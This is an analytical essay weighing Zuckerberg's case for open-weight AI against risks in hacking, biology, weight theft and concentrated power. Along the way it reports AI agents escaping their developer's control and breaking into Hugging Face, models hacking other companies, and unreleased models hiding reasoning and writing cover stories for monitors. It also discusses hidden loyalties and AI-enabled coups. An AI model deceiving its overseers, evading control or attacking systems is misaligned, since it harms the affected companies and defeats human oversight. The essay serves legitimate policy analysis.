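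This is good evidence for part of Zuckerberg's argument. He used it in his Meta essay a few weeks later, writing that companies such as Hugging Face had relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". But Hugging Face reports that its staff used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack. It lists the repairs separately and does not credit the model with them. It also writes that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

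Willison nevertheless called it the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts defenders. The attacking agents had no safeguards, while the defenders ran into safeguards that could not distinguish them from criminals. A company with closed models could reduce this problem by verifying the identity of security teams and giving them a less restricted model. But a victim would have to arrange this before the attack, and still send its secrets to another company. Open weights solve both problems for a victim with enough hardware to run a large model.

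The break-in itself gives less support to the idea that large, well-equipped actors will keep small, bad ones in check. The stronger AI was on the attacking side. It belonged to OpenAI, one of the best-equipped companies in the world, and nobody there had meant to attack Hugging Face. Defensive AI helped to detect and investigate the intruder but did not keep it out. The case doesn't show whether open weights lead to more attacks, because the attacking agents ran on closed models, but it does show that closed weights don't prevent attacks when the developer loses control of its own system.

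Zuckerberg's critics and some of his allies drew opposite conclusions from such incidents. In Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, points to at least three recent cases in which AI models hacked other companies. One of the models was Meta's. Aguirre asks why Meta thinks anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, says in the same article that people need shared access to open AI to protect things like voting systems from AI hackers. Both can be right, since defenders may need good models they can run themselves, and spreading those models may still do nothing to make an AI agent obey its owner.

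Zuckerberg repeated the argument in September 2026 on Alex Heath's Sources podcast. He said that if one AI can hack systems, the answer is to give everyone an AI to harden their own, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*. This argument supports wide access, but a company can also provide that through an app or an API, so it doesn't by itself justify releasing downloadable weights. The best example so far of a reason to release them is the trouble Hugging Face staff had with closed models.

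### Why biology is harder to defend

Patel's question about bioweapons has proved much harder for Zuckerberg to answer than the one about hackers. A software company can repair a program and send the new version to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can update human bodies that way. Defending against a new disease means noticing it, limiting its spread, treating people, and developing and distributing a vaccine.

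Covid-19 vaccines were developed extraordinarily fast, but they still took most of a year, largely because of testing and production. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days. Regulators in Britain and the United States first authorised Covid vaccines in December, after companies had tested them on tens of thousands of people and built up production. Better AI would have saved little time on the design, because that step was already quick. It could perhaps shorten trials by choosing better candidates, but people would still have to run the trials, make the doses and persuade others to take them.

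*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that a defender's better AI would help enough even with the science. A very capable model for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one, because curing a body can be much harder than harming it. The paper also considers fields in which models approach a ceiling, where more compute gives hardly any further advantage. Defenders' larger data centres then help them much less, and whether they can cope depends on whether the technology itself favours attack or defence. There is little evidence on which side biology favours, but Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

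Publishing knowledge doesn't help defenders equally in every field. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes a comparison by the legal scholar Peter Swire between open-source software and military defences. Swire argued that programmers gain from publishing code because flaws are hard to hide and knowledge of a flaw prompts someone to fix it. An army doesn't publish the location of its land mines, since it has little to learn from outsiders. Biology shares features of both, because scientists need to know how diseases work in order to treat them, but publishing a weakness of the human body doesn't remove it.

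In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg was more cautious about biology than about hacking. He called for "additional humility" because there are few historical precedents for judging how likely an attack is. He noted that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He wrote that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful cases start to appear.

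Lack of money may explain the good record, but so may lack of skill, which is less reassuring. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had spent years trying to make biological weapons. It had plenty of money and intended to kill people, but its biological attacks caused no known deaths. If groups like this fail mainly for lack of expertise, a model that supplies it could quickly make the record worse. Waiting for harmful cases is also a weak plan for open weights in particular, because Meta couldn't withdraw the model after the first one.

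The defences Zuckerberg proposes against biological attack are mostly physical and regulatory. He wants governments to limit the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he thinks is easier than controlling knowledge. He also wants regulators to test and approve new treatments faster. Both would help whether or not AI companies release weights. This argument is quite different from the one he gave Patel, because if laws and their enforcement keep an attacker from obtaining a dangerous material, it makes little difference who has the stronger AI. If people depend on these controls for protection, governments need them in place before a model that could help such an attacker becomes freely available.

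### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

In 2024 Zuckerberg suggested to Patel that developers could leave certain knowledge out of a model's training. This would avoid the problem he conceded with safeguards, because removing them can't reveal knowledge the model never had. Developers have since tried this, with mixed results.

The most encouraging results on filtering training data come from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. Their filtered models resisted later attempts to teach them about biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But the models could still use the missing information if someone supplied it with a question, for example through a search tool. By late 2026 people routinely gave models access to search, so filtering protects best against dangerous knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

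Hacking ability is harder to remove by filtering training data. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, having removed material on cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored only 33%, so the filtering undid less than a fifth of the improvement since that model. This is probably because most of hacking is understanding how programs work, and a developer can't remove that understanding without ruining the model's ability to program.

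Filtering also conflicts with Zuckerberg's own argument that defenders with strong AI will keep hackers in check, because removing hacking knowledge from open models weakens the defenders who rely on those models. The Hugging Face staff, for example, needed a model that understood attack commands. The conflict is milder in biology, where very few people need detailed knowledge of weapons to do useful work, and a developer could give those few access by other means.

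### How much one more open model adds

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg also responded to concerns about misuse with the marginal-risk argument, which doesn't depend on defenders. He wrote that models learn from information already on the internet, so the starting point should be whether a model enables more harm than a quick Google search does.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a careful version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to go through six steps: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, show what risk open models add, consider how easily people can defend against that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainty. They then examined earlier studies of misuse, including work on cyberattacks and bioweapons, and concluded that the research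 was not good enough to show how much risk open models added beyond that of existing technology.

They applied their method to sexual images made without the subject's consent and found that open image models already added considerable risk, and that good defences were hard to find. They judged the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low at the time, partly because defenders could use the same tools.

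*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more demanding test that OpenAI ran before it released its gpt-oss models. The researchers acted as a capable attacker with a lot of compute. They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, and trained one version to be as good as possible at biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser. They trained another on hacking challenges. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and of open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

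Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger threshold for both biology and cybersecurity. gpt-oss may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but on most of the biology tests at least one of them came close to it without any special training. OpenAI took this as a reason to go ahead with the release.

This study's design improves on testing a model with its safeguards in place, because it starts from Patel's objection. If anyone can remove the safeguards, the developer should remove them first and test what the model can do without them. Its weakness is that OpenAI tested its own product against its own threshold, although it asked outside experts to review the method. Attackers may also find methods that OpenAI's staff missed, and they will have better tools every year to use on the same weights.

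Comparing a release with other open models can also hide how risk builds up. Suppose ten companies in turn each release a model slightly more capable than the last. Each can truthfully say it added very little, yet the tenth model may be far more dangerous than the first. Comparing each release with a world without any capable open models would avoid this, but using that comparison would mean holding one company responsible for risks that others had already created. Developers could reasonably report both comparisons, because a company deciding about one model needs to know how much risk it adds, while a government deciding about open models in general needs to know the total risk.

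The best evidence from laboratory biology is still fairly reassuring about models from 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also didn't test how much models help people with real training.

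Kapoor and colleagues are still right that anyone who opposes a release should say what risk it adds, and compared with what. Their reply also worked quite well for the Llama models of 2023 and 2024, which had modest abilities in dangerous fields and closed rivals that were at least as good. Their finding about automated hacking no longer holds as they stated it. The ExploitGym results and the Hugging Face break-in show that the best models now do work that a search engine can't, and Moonshot's scores show how quickly open models are gaining the same skills. Defenders can use those models too, as Kapoor and colleagues expected, but a developer that releases one can no longer assume that it adds little risk.

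## The argument that secrecy will not stop Chinese espionage

Zuckerberg argued in his open letter of July 2024 that closing American models, as some people wanted, would not keep them from China. He wrote that America's adversaries "are great at espionage", that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from operating in a way that would make theft harder. If all models were closed, he expected a few big companies and America's rivals to have the best AI while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without.

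His closest spoken version, in the Chang interview, leaves out theft but ends in much the same recommendation. He wrote in the letter that companies should work with the government towards a lasting "first-mover advantage", and in Coconote's transcript he wants national defence to have a "perpetual first mover advantage". The steps of the written argument are roughly these:

1. A capable state can steal the weights of any leading American model.
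2. So keeping models closed denies China little.
3. Keeping them closed does deny them to small firms, universities and allies.
4. So releasing the weights costs the US little and gains it a good deal.

### How a state could steal a model

The claim that a model fits on a thumb drive is only slightly exaggerated. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each and fit on the largest thumb drives sold. Getting the file out over a network is harder. If a company limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief would need over nine days to copy Llama 3.1, and about 46 days to copy a model with two trillion weights.

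*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, gives a much fuller account of the problem. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a known flaw in outdated software. A spy agency can also bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. It can tamper with equipment before the company buys it, or plant a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods, though not necessarily against an AI company.

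RAND then defined five levels of security by the attackers that a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups |
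| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

By RAND's definition, the top states can run more than 100 standard operations a year. They rarely mount top-priority operations, in which a dedicated team tailors its research to one target. China would probably have to use one of these rare operations against a company at level 4, and a model well ahead of anything in China would be an obvious reason to do so.

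There appears to be no public audit of which level each company has reached. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues come closest in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND's study of how to protect technical know-how. They write that the measures at the lower levels resemble good practice that most leading developers "might already be implementing". That is a guess, and it concerns the levels that don't stop states. At the upper levels, a company protecting its know-how could need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work and travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of this might take years of preparation and help from the government.

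The Hugging Face break-in doesn't inspire confidence either, since OpenAI couldn't contain agents that were not even working for a foreign intelligence service.

Zuckerberg's first premise is therefore about right for a state that makes one company its top priority. But a company's security depends partly on its leaders' decisions, including his own at Meta, and he wrote as though poor security were a fixed fact about technology companies. RAND considers weights easier to protect than most of what an AI company knows, because few employees need to read the whole file. A company can let other employees use the model through software that makes copying difficult, and can use hardware to limit how fast data leaves the building.

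Zuckerberg's later proposal to give the government unfinished versions of new models would make theft easier, unless the government guarded its copies as well as the companies did. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among its 38 attack routes, and says many other protections depend on keeping the weights in a few closely watched places.

### How China can catch up without stealing weights

Chinese companies can learn a good deal from an American model without stealing it. Distillation requires only a model's answers, which the companies can collect from a closed model by sending it a very large number of questions, perhaps through many accounts. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing this in 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

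RAND lists distillation as an attack route, alongside bribery and break-ins. Zuckerberg disagrees. In his Meta essay of August 2026, he defended "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe" and wrote that the US could not lead in open models if it restricted its own use of distillation. He was concerned with American developers, but the principle applies equally to DeepSeek. It doesn't cover the theft of weights, because customers of a closed model can observe its answers but not its weights.

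He had been more worried in 2025 about what a developer might pick up from a foreign model along with its abilities. He told Patel that a model with ties to another government might put flaws into its code for that country's spies to use later. He said that distilling ordinary language was "quite fraught" because a model's values come with it. He was fairly confident that developers could safely distil reasoning in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, if they also used security filters and had experts test the result.

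Distillation weakens the case for secrecy, because rivals can copy some of a model's abilities if a company sells access to it, however well the company guards the weights. But the company can limit how many questions each account asks and close suspicious-looking accounts, and outsiders cannot distil a model that it uses only internally. After an open release, a rival can download the model itself and distil it into a smaller one with no limit on the number of questions.

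Technical know-how is harder to guard than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a useful method may be conveyed by a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. They alleged that he had pasted the material into a note-taking app and saved it as PDFs. A spy who steals only know-how still has to find the chips and train a model, which takes months, while one who steals the weights can skip the training.

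Finally, Chinese researchers make progress of their own. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2025 that DeepSeek had "a good team" and had made impressive low-level improvements that American labs had never needed to attempt. By August 2026, Fortune (2026) described the open models of DeepSeek and Moonshot as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. Such closeness doesn't prove that secrecy has failed, though people sometimes take it as proof. An outsider comparing two models can't easily tell how much the weaker one's developer stole, distilled or worked out alone, and only theft and distillation have anything to do with what American companies keep secret.

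### How much time secrecy buys

Zuckerberg moves from "China can steal models" to "closing them won't work", and this is the weakest step in the argument. A theft can fail, and a successful one takes time. Suppose the chance of theft is p, a successful theft takes t months, and a rival that doesn't steal the model needs T months to match it by other means. The average delay from keeping the weights secret is then:

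p × t + (1 − p) × T

As an illustration, take a 50% chance of theft, three months for the theft, and twelve months for a rival to catch up otherwise. Secrecy buys 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 12, or 7.5 months on average. If the company publishes the weights at once, it buys none. The next table keeps the twelve months and makes the spies better:

| Chance of theft | Months until the theft succeeds | Average delay in months |
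|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 3 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.0 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Secrecy is futile only if theft is nearly certain and nearly immediate, or if the rival would catch up almost at once without stealing anything.

Theft might plausibly be both prompt and undetected. RAND writes that most state-level intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. An intruder already in the right place could copy each new model as soon as it finished training. Secrecy would then be worse than useless, because American officials would plan around a lead they didn't have. Zuckerberg's argument requires something close to this to be true of every leading company, but his letter calls the theft only "relatively easy", which is a weaker claim.

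The time a rival would need without theft matters just as much. In July 2024 Zuckerberg thought the US could realistically hope to stay six to eight months ahead. If a rival would need seven months rather than twelve, the average delay in the first row falls from 7.5 months to five. As Chinese developers get closer through their own work or distillation, secrecy delays them less and theft saves them less time.

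An average also doesn't show how much the outcomes differ. In the first example, the rival gets the model after either three months or twelve, and the Americans may not find out which until much later. That makes the delay less useful to an army or a security agency than a guaranteed 7.5-month lead.

Even a state that steals a model on the first day gets less than it would from an open release. It has to hide the theft, so its companies can't easily sell products built on the stolen weights, and it has no obvious reason to share the weights. After an open release, any company, criminal or government can download the weights without having to hide it. Researchers linked to China's army, for example, built on an early Llama model, which they didn't need to steal.

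China's ability to steal a model's weights also doesn't show that other attackers could. A company at RAND's level 3 might lose its weights to Chinese intelligence and still keep them from a criminal gang or a terrorist group. The spying argument therefore doesn't justify making the model available to those groups. Zuckerberg would have to justify that with his separate argument about stronger defenders.

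### "Even a two-month advantage"

In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg called AI probably the most competitive industry in history. He wrote that other companies copy an innovation within months, but customers want the most advanced model, so "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable".

That is hard to reconcile with dismissing secrecy in 2024. If a rival would otherwise need a year to catch up, secrecy delays the rival by slightly more than two months on average, even when the company has a 90% chance of having its weights stolen within a month. If the theft takes two months or longer, secrecy delays the rival at least that long, even when the theft is certain to succeed.

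Zuckerberg does have a reply, since he was writing mainly about who has the best product on sale and may think that leads come from speed rather than security. In the essay he names three main ways for policy to affect the American lead, and guarding weights isn't one of them: how fast the country builds data centres and power plants, whether new rules slow its own labs, and whether export controls slow foreign ones. Strict security also slows labs down, as the restrictions on work and travel at RAND's upper levels suggest. In the 2024 letter he had already warned that confining American innovation to closed development would raise the chance that the US doesn't lead at all.

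The reply has some merit, but a company can move fast and still keep its weights private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so with their best models and stayed at the front. Anyone who prefers openness on these grounds would have to show that it speeds up American labs more than Chinese ones, and some of the benefit clearly goes abroad. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that companies around the world had built new models with the architecture of Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter version (the network's design, as distinct from its weights). The Chinese start-up 01.AI had acknowledged in November 2023 that its Yi model used Llama's architecture.

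However fast Meta works, if it publishes its best model on the day it finishes, a Chinese lab has that model the same day. Meta can be ahead only in the model it hasn't released yet, or in the computing power and skill to use the one it has. Speed is therefore a good reason to think a company can release last year's model and still stay ahead. With its newest model, the company's lead over the people who download it lasts only as long as it delays release, and during that delay it relies on secrecy.

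### Export controls on chips

Zuckerberg thinks some efforts to deny technology to China work. When Patel asked him in April 2025 whether China might win by building power plants and data centres faster, he said that American export controls on chips were "clearly working in a way". DeepSeek had to use the weakened chips that Nvidia could legally sell in China, and its engineers spent their time getting more out of them. He thought this was why DeepSeek's models handled only text while new American ones also handled images and voice. In the 2026 essay he wrote that the controls had slowed foreign labs and that the US should continue them.

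He can consistently hold both views. Only a few companies make chips, and smugglers can't copy them, but someone who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as they like. Chip controls also limit what a thief can do with the weights. RAND notes that a person who has stolen them needs little more than the model's architecture, which is easier to get, and enough computing power to run it. Running a model for one user takes little computing power, but running it for a whole country, or as many thousands of hacking agents at once, takes a large number of good chips. Zuckerberg could fairly argue that the US should guard the chips and give away the weights. This would be a better argument than the one in his letter, because it doesn't assume that spies can't be stopped.

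The chip controls didn't stop DeepSeek from producing a text model that Zuckerberg put "in the same ballpark" as Llama 4, but he thought they were worth having because they slowed the company down and made it work harder. Keeping weights secret might well do the same, yet he rejected it in 2024 on the ground that China would get the models anyway. If a partial delay is enough to justify chip controls, he needs some other reason to reject secrecy for weights.

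### Who goes without when models stay closed

The other reason is that secrecy also disadvantages Americans, and Zuckerberg's argument is stronger here. An American university loses something when Meta keeps a model closed, but not when Nvidia can't sell its best chips in China. This is also the step of the argument that he clearly made aloud. In Cheung's extracts, he says that many people can't fine-tune or build leading models and are "limited to what large labs do". He told Chang that start-ups, companies and even governments would need custom models, which were really hard to build on closed systems.

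He overstated the loss when he wrote that such users would miss out. They can still pay for a closed model through an API. They lose the control and the view of the internals that come with the weights, which matter a good deal to a safety researcher or a hospital with private records, but much less to a shop that wants a chatbot. A start-up that can't get American weights can also use the strong open models that Chinese companies now publish. A company could still give allied governments the weights under guard, though each new copy would be another target for spies.

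Whether the loss outweighs the delay depends on how far the model is ahead of what China already has. If Chinese labs can match it, secrecy achieves nothing, and Zuckerberg's conclusion holds even without espionage. If it is a year ahead, there is a great deal to protect. Llama 3.1 was somewhere in between. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, five months after Zuckerberg's letter, and it beat the largest Llama 3.1 model on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. If DeepSeek would have built V3 just as soon without Llama, withholding Llama 3.1 could have delayed China's access to a model of that quality by about five months at most.

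## The argument that concentrated AI power is the greater danger

If American companies managed to keep their best models secret, a few of them would have AI that nobody else had. Zuckerberg worried about this a year before he published his letter about Chinese spies. In June 2023, Fridman suggested that building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) might make Zuckerberg the most powerful man in the world, and asked him whether the power would corrupt him.

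Zuckerberg replied, "What a question," and then talked about organisations. He didn't think it would be best for the world if "any small number of organizations" had such a system and it wasn't more broadly available. He said that "unipolar advances" and imbalances of power had led to "weird situations" in the past, and that this was one reason open source was generally the right approach. He never said whether he would be corrupted, but that would matter less if many people had the technology.

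He went further with Patel in April 2024, first saying that concentrated AI could be "as dangerous as it being widespread" and a few minutes later calling it "potentially a much bigger risk". The thought of "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI" kept him up at night, and he said that actor might be a hostile government or a company. Patel asked if he meant that such an actor could overthrow the government with a weapon nobody else had. "Or just cause a lot of mayhem," Zuckerberg replied. He thought the best protection was good open-source AI that became the standard, because it would keep the playing field "even and balanced".

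In his August 2026 Meta essay, Zuckerberg argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he expected justice to be fairer and more efficient than it is now, since people today often have very unequal lawyers.

The lawsuit example is persuasive, but it suits his argument unusually well, because one side's gain is the other's loss and a judge enforces the result. Like his hacking example, it supports wide access to AI, but open weights matter only if the litigant can't rely on the company running the model, for instance because they are suing Meta and their AI lawyer runs on Meta's computers.

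A month later Zuckerberg applied the argument to his competitors. The Next Web quotes him on the Sources podcast calling it "quite dangerous" that some labs were training more advanced models and "not even releasing them". In 2024 he had feared an untrustworthy actor, but by 2026 it no longer mattered much to his argument whether the lab was trustworthy. He wrote in the essay that a lab keeping a powerful model to itself was the path to a superintelligence nobody could check, however the lab "rationalizes" it as safety. In Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026), he said centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing.

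Someone can agree with much of this argument and still oppose open weights, because Zuckerberg treats three separate claims as one. He claims that a large gap in AI power is dangerous, that releasing weights narrows the gap, and that narrowing it is worth the resulting misuse.

### Why a large gap is dangerous

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how a small group could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. At present a coup needs the help of many people, who can refuse. The August 1991 coup attempt in the Soviet Union failed partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. Once AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

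Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The leaders of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty to themselves into systems that an army later uses. Or a few people with exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion could use those abilities to build power until nobody could stop them.

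Zuckerberg's argument is right about one serious danger, that a few people could have exclusive access to better AI, but wide release does little about two others. The first is a president with an army of loyal robots, who wouldn't need better AI than the public has. Citizens with copies of Llama could do little against that army. The second is a model with hidden loyalties. Open weights would let outsiders look for them, but researchers have no reliable way to find them, and a popular open model could carry them into many more places.

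Zuckerberg has also become more worried about how fast a gap could open. In 2024 he told Patel that he didn't think "the runaway case" was particularly likely, because chips and energy would limit how quickly AI could improve. In the 2026 essay he considered an AI that improves itself and gets 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. A lab with such a system could have more effective computing power than everyone else combined, even if it owned a small part of the world's hardware.

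The part can be very small. If a lab has a share s of the world's compute and uses it e times as efficiently as everyone else, it overtakes the rest together when:

s × e > 1 − s, or s > 1 / (1 + e)

The lab needs just under 1% of the world's compute if it is a hundred times as efficient, and about 9% if it is ten times as efficient. These figures hold only if nobody else gets the improvement, but Zuckerberg wrote in the same essay that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months. The danger is therefore greatest if the leader can use those months to do something decisive or to find the next improvement before anyone has copied the last.

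### The models that Anthropic and OpenAI have not released

By November 2026 such a gap existed, though nobody outside the companies could say how large it was. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold. They said Anthropic's had already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open for more than 150 years. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, which is the situation Zuckerberg's essay describes as the most dangerous.

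This is good evidence that the gap he fears is real, but poor evidence for his remedy. According to Mills's sources, the companies were withholding the models because they were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If the developer can't control a model, everyone who downloads its published weights will have the same problem.

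Keeping a model unreleased isn't safe either. Unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Zuckerberg agrees, but unlike Anthropic, he expects other people's AI to provide the missing control. He writes in the essay that he wants as many people and businesses as possible to have agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that share their owners' goals, so that the agents compete and check each other as people do in an economy.

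For this to work, the agents have to serve their owners. Zuckerberg argued that people won't give sensitive tasks to agents they don't trust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising them, "we will have solved alignment". But mass adoption would show only that people trust their agents, and they could be wrong to trust a model that hides its reasoning. If one open model also becomes the standard, as he hoped in 2024, a billion agents built on the same weights would tend to share the same faults and could all fail their owners in the same way. The essay's proposal for several labs whose models have different values partly meets this objection.

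In 2023 he had been more cautious about agents. He told Fridman that intelligence and autonomy are separable, and compared a very intelligent AI to the neocortex, which does our thinking but serves the impulses of an older part of the brain. A virus is simple and still does great harm by spreading itself, so he thought people had to be careful about autonomy in particular. He wanted progress on governing it before anyone built systems that make many decisions on their own. By September 2026 Meta was offering the public an agent called Muse that works around the clock, and his plan for keeping superintelligence under control depended on billions of agents like it.

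### The same weights with a hundred times the compute

In the 2024 conversation, Patel said Meta would have 350,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, by the end of that year. If Meta gave the weights of its best model to an organisation with 3,500 GPUs, which would be a lot for a university, both would then have the same model, but Meta would have a hundred times as many chips to run it on.

How much this matters depends on the task. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a fixed, independent chance of success, and that both sides can tell when they have solved it. The smaller organisation can afford 10 attempts and Meta can afford 1,000:

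| Chance of success per attempt | Smaller organisation solves it | Meta solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Meta is only about one and a half times as likely to succeed on the easiest problem, but about 95 times as likely on the hardest, where it keeps nearly all of its hundredfold advantage. The hard problems, such as inventing a weapon or breaking into a well-defended network, are also the ones that worry people who write about coups.

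The release still helps the smaller organisation a lot, though it leaves Meta far ahead. Suppose that without it the organisation would have had an older model with a tenth of the chance of success per attempt. On a problem that the new model solves once in a thousand tries, the release raises the organisation's chance from 0.1% to 1% and cuts Meta's advantage from about 630 to one to about 63 to one.

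Real attempts aren't independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so running more of them should help less. But Meta can use its extra chips to train the model further, while the smaller organisation has to use roughly the model it downloaded, so their weights are likely to be equal only on the day of the release.

A release also can't lift anyone above the level of the company that makes it. Fortune notes that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When Meta publishes a model weaker than theirs, universities and small companies get closer to the leaders, but the leaders can also download the model and use any good ideas in it. Zuckerberg can help those behind Meta catch up to it on his own, but to narrow Meta's gap with the leaders, he has to build a better model or persuade them to publish theirs.

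Even the hardware is out of reach for individuals. In Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, he says he doesn't expect billions of people to "buy a Mac Studio and configure it and run it at their home". Most people would use superintelligence on Meta's servers, partly for free and partly by bidding for computing power in an auction. An auction may allocate scarce chips efficiently, but it gives more intelligence to people who can pay more. Meta could also change the terms or close an account.

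Downloadable weights give the most independence to those who can afford to run a strong model but not to train one, such as a mid-sized country, a hospital group or a large newspaper. With the weights, they can keep using the model during a dispute with the company that made it. API access can't guarantee this, which is the best reason to think that releasing weights spreads power in a way that access alone does not.

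### Whether a narrower gap is worth the misuse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the main theoretical reason to doubt this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will eventually gain abilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it changes how it governs itself. He argues that at present governments can't reliably stop individuals before they act, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would cause mass destruction if they could.

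Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with metal, glass and a source of electricity. If a million people could do this and each year one in a million wanted to, the world would lose about one city a year.

Giving everyone the same power doesn't make people safer if that power, like a bomb, can't block an attack of the same kind. People with bombs can only threaten to retaliate, which doesn't deter an attacker who is willing to die. Zuckerberg's courtroom analogy doesn't cover this case, because it doesn't give each lawyer the power to destroy the building.

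Zuckerberg has a serious reply, which is to ask who would run the alternative. Bostrom thinks that stabilising a vulnerable world might take very extensive surveillance and effective global government, and he accepts that a despot could abuse both. Superintelligence might make that abuse permanent. In the essay, Zuckerberg wrote that hoping for an absolute power to look after humanity has historically not led to safe outcomes. Bostrom also doesn't claim to know that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident it is false.

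The disagreement is partly a factual one about whether any AI model can give a small group the means to kill millions. If none can, Zuckerberg's case is much stronger. If one can, most likely with a biological weapon, then giving it to more people increases the danger, however evenly they share the power. Both dangers grow as models become more capable, because the owner gains more by keeping the model private and a murderer gains more by downloading it. The concentration argument is therefore hardest to apply to the most capable models, even though concentrated power is most dangerous there.

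A release is permanent, so it is usually safer to wait. The exception is when somebody might use the unreleased model to take power in the meantime, because a successful takeover could be just as hard to reverse.

Companies and governments can also reduce exclusive access without giving a model to everyone. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies share their most advanced systems with several independent parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Zuckerberg's plan to give the US government early versions of new models would widen access slightly, but only to one more party, which already controls an army. Giving the same access to a court, a legislature and a few competing labs would do more to prevent a coup, and would add far less misuse than letting the public download the models.

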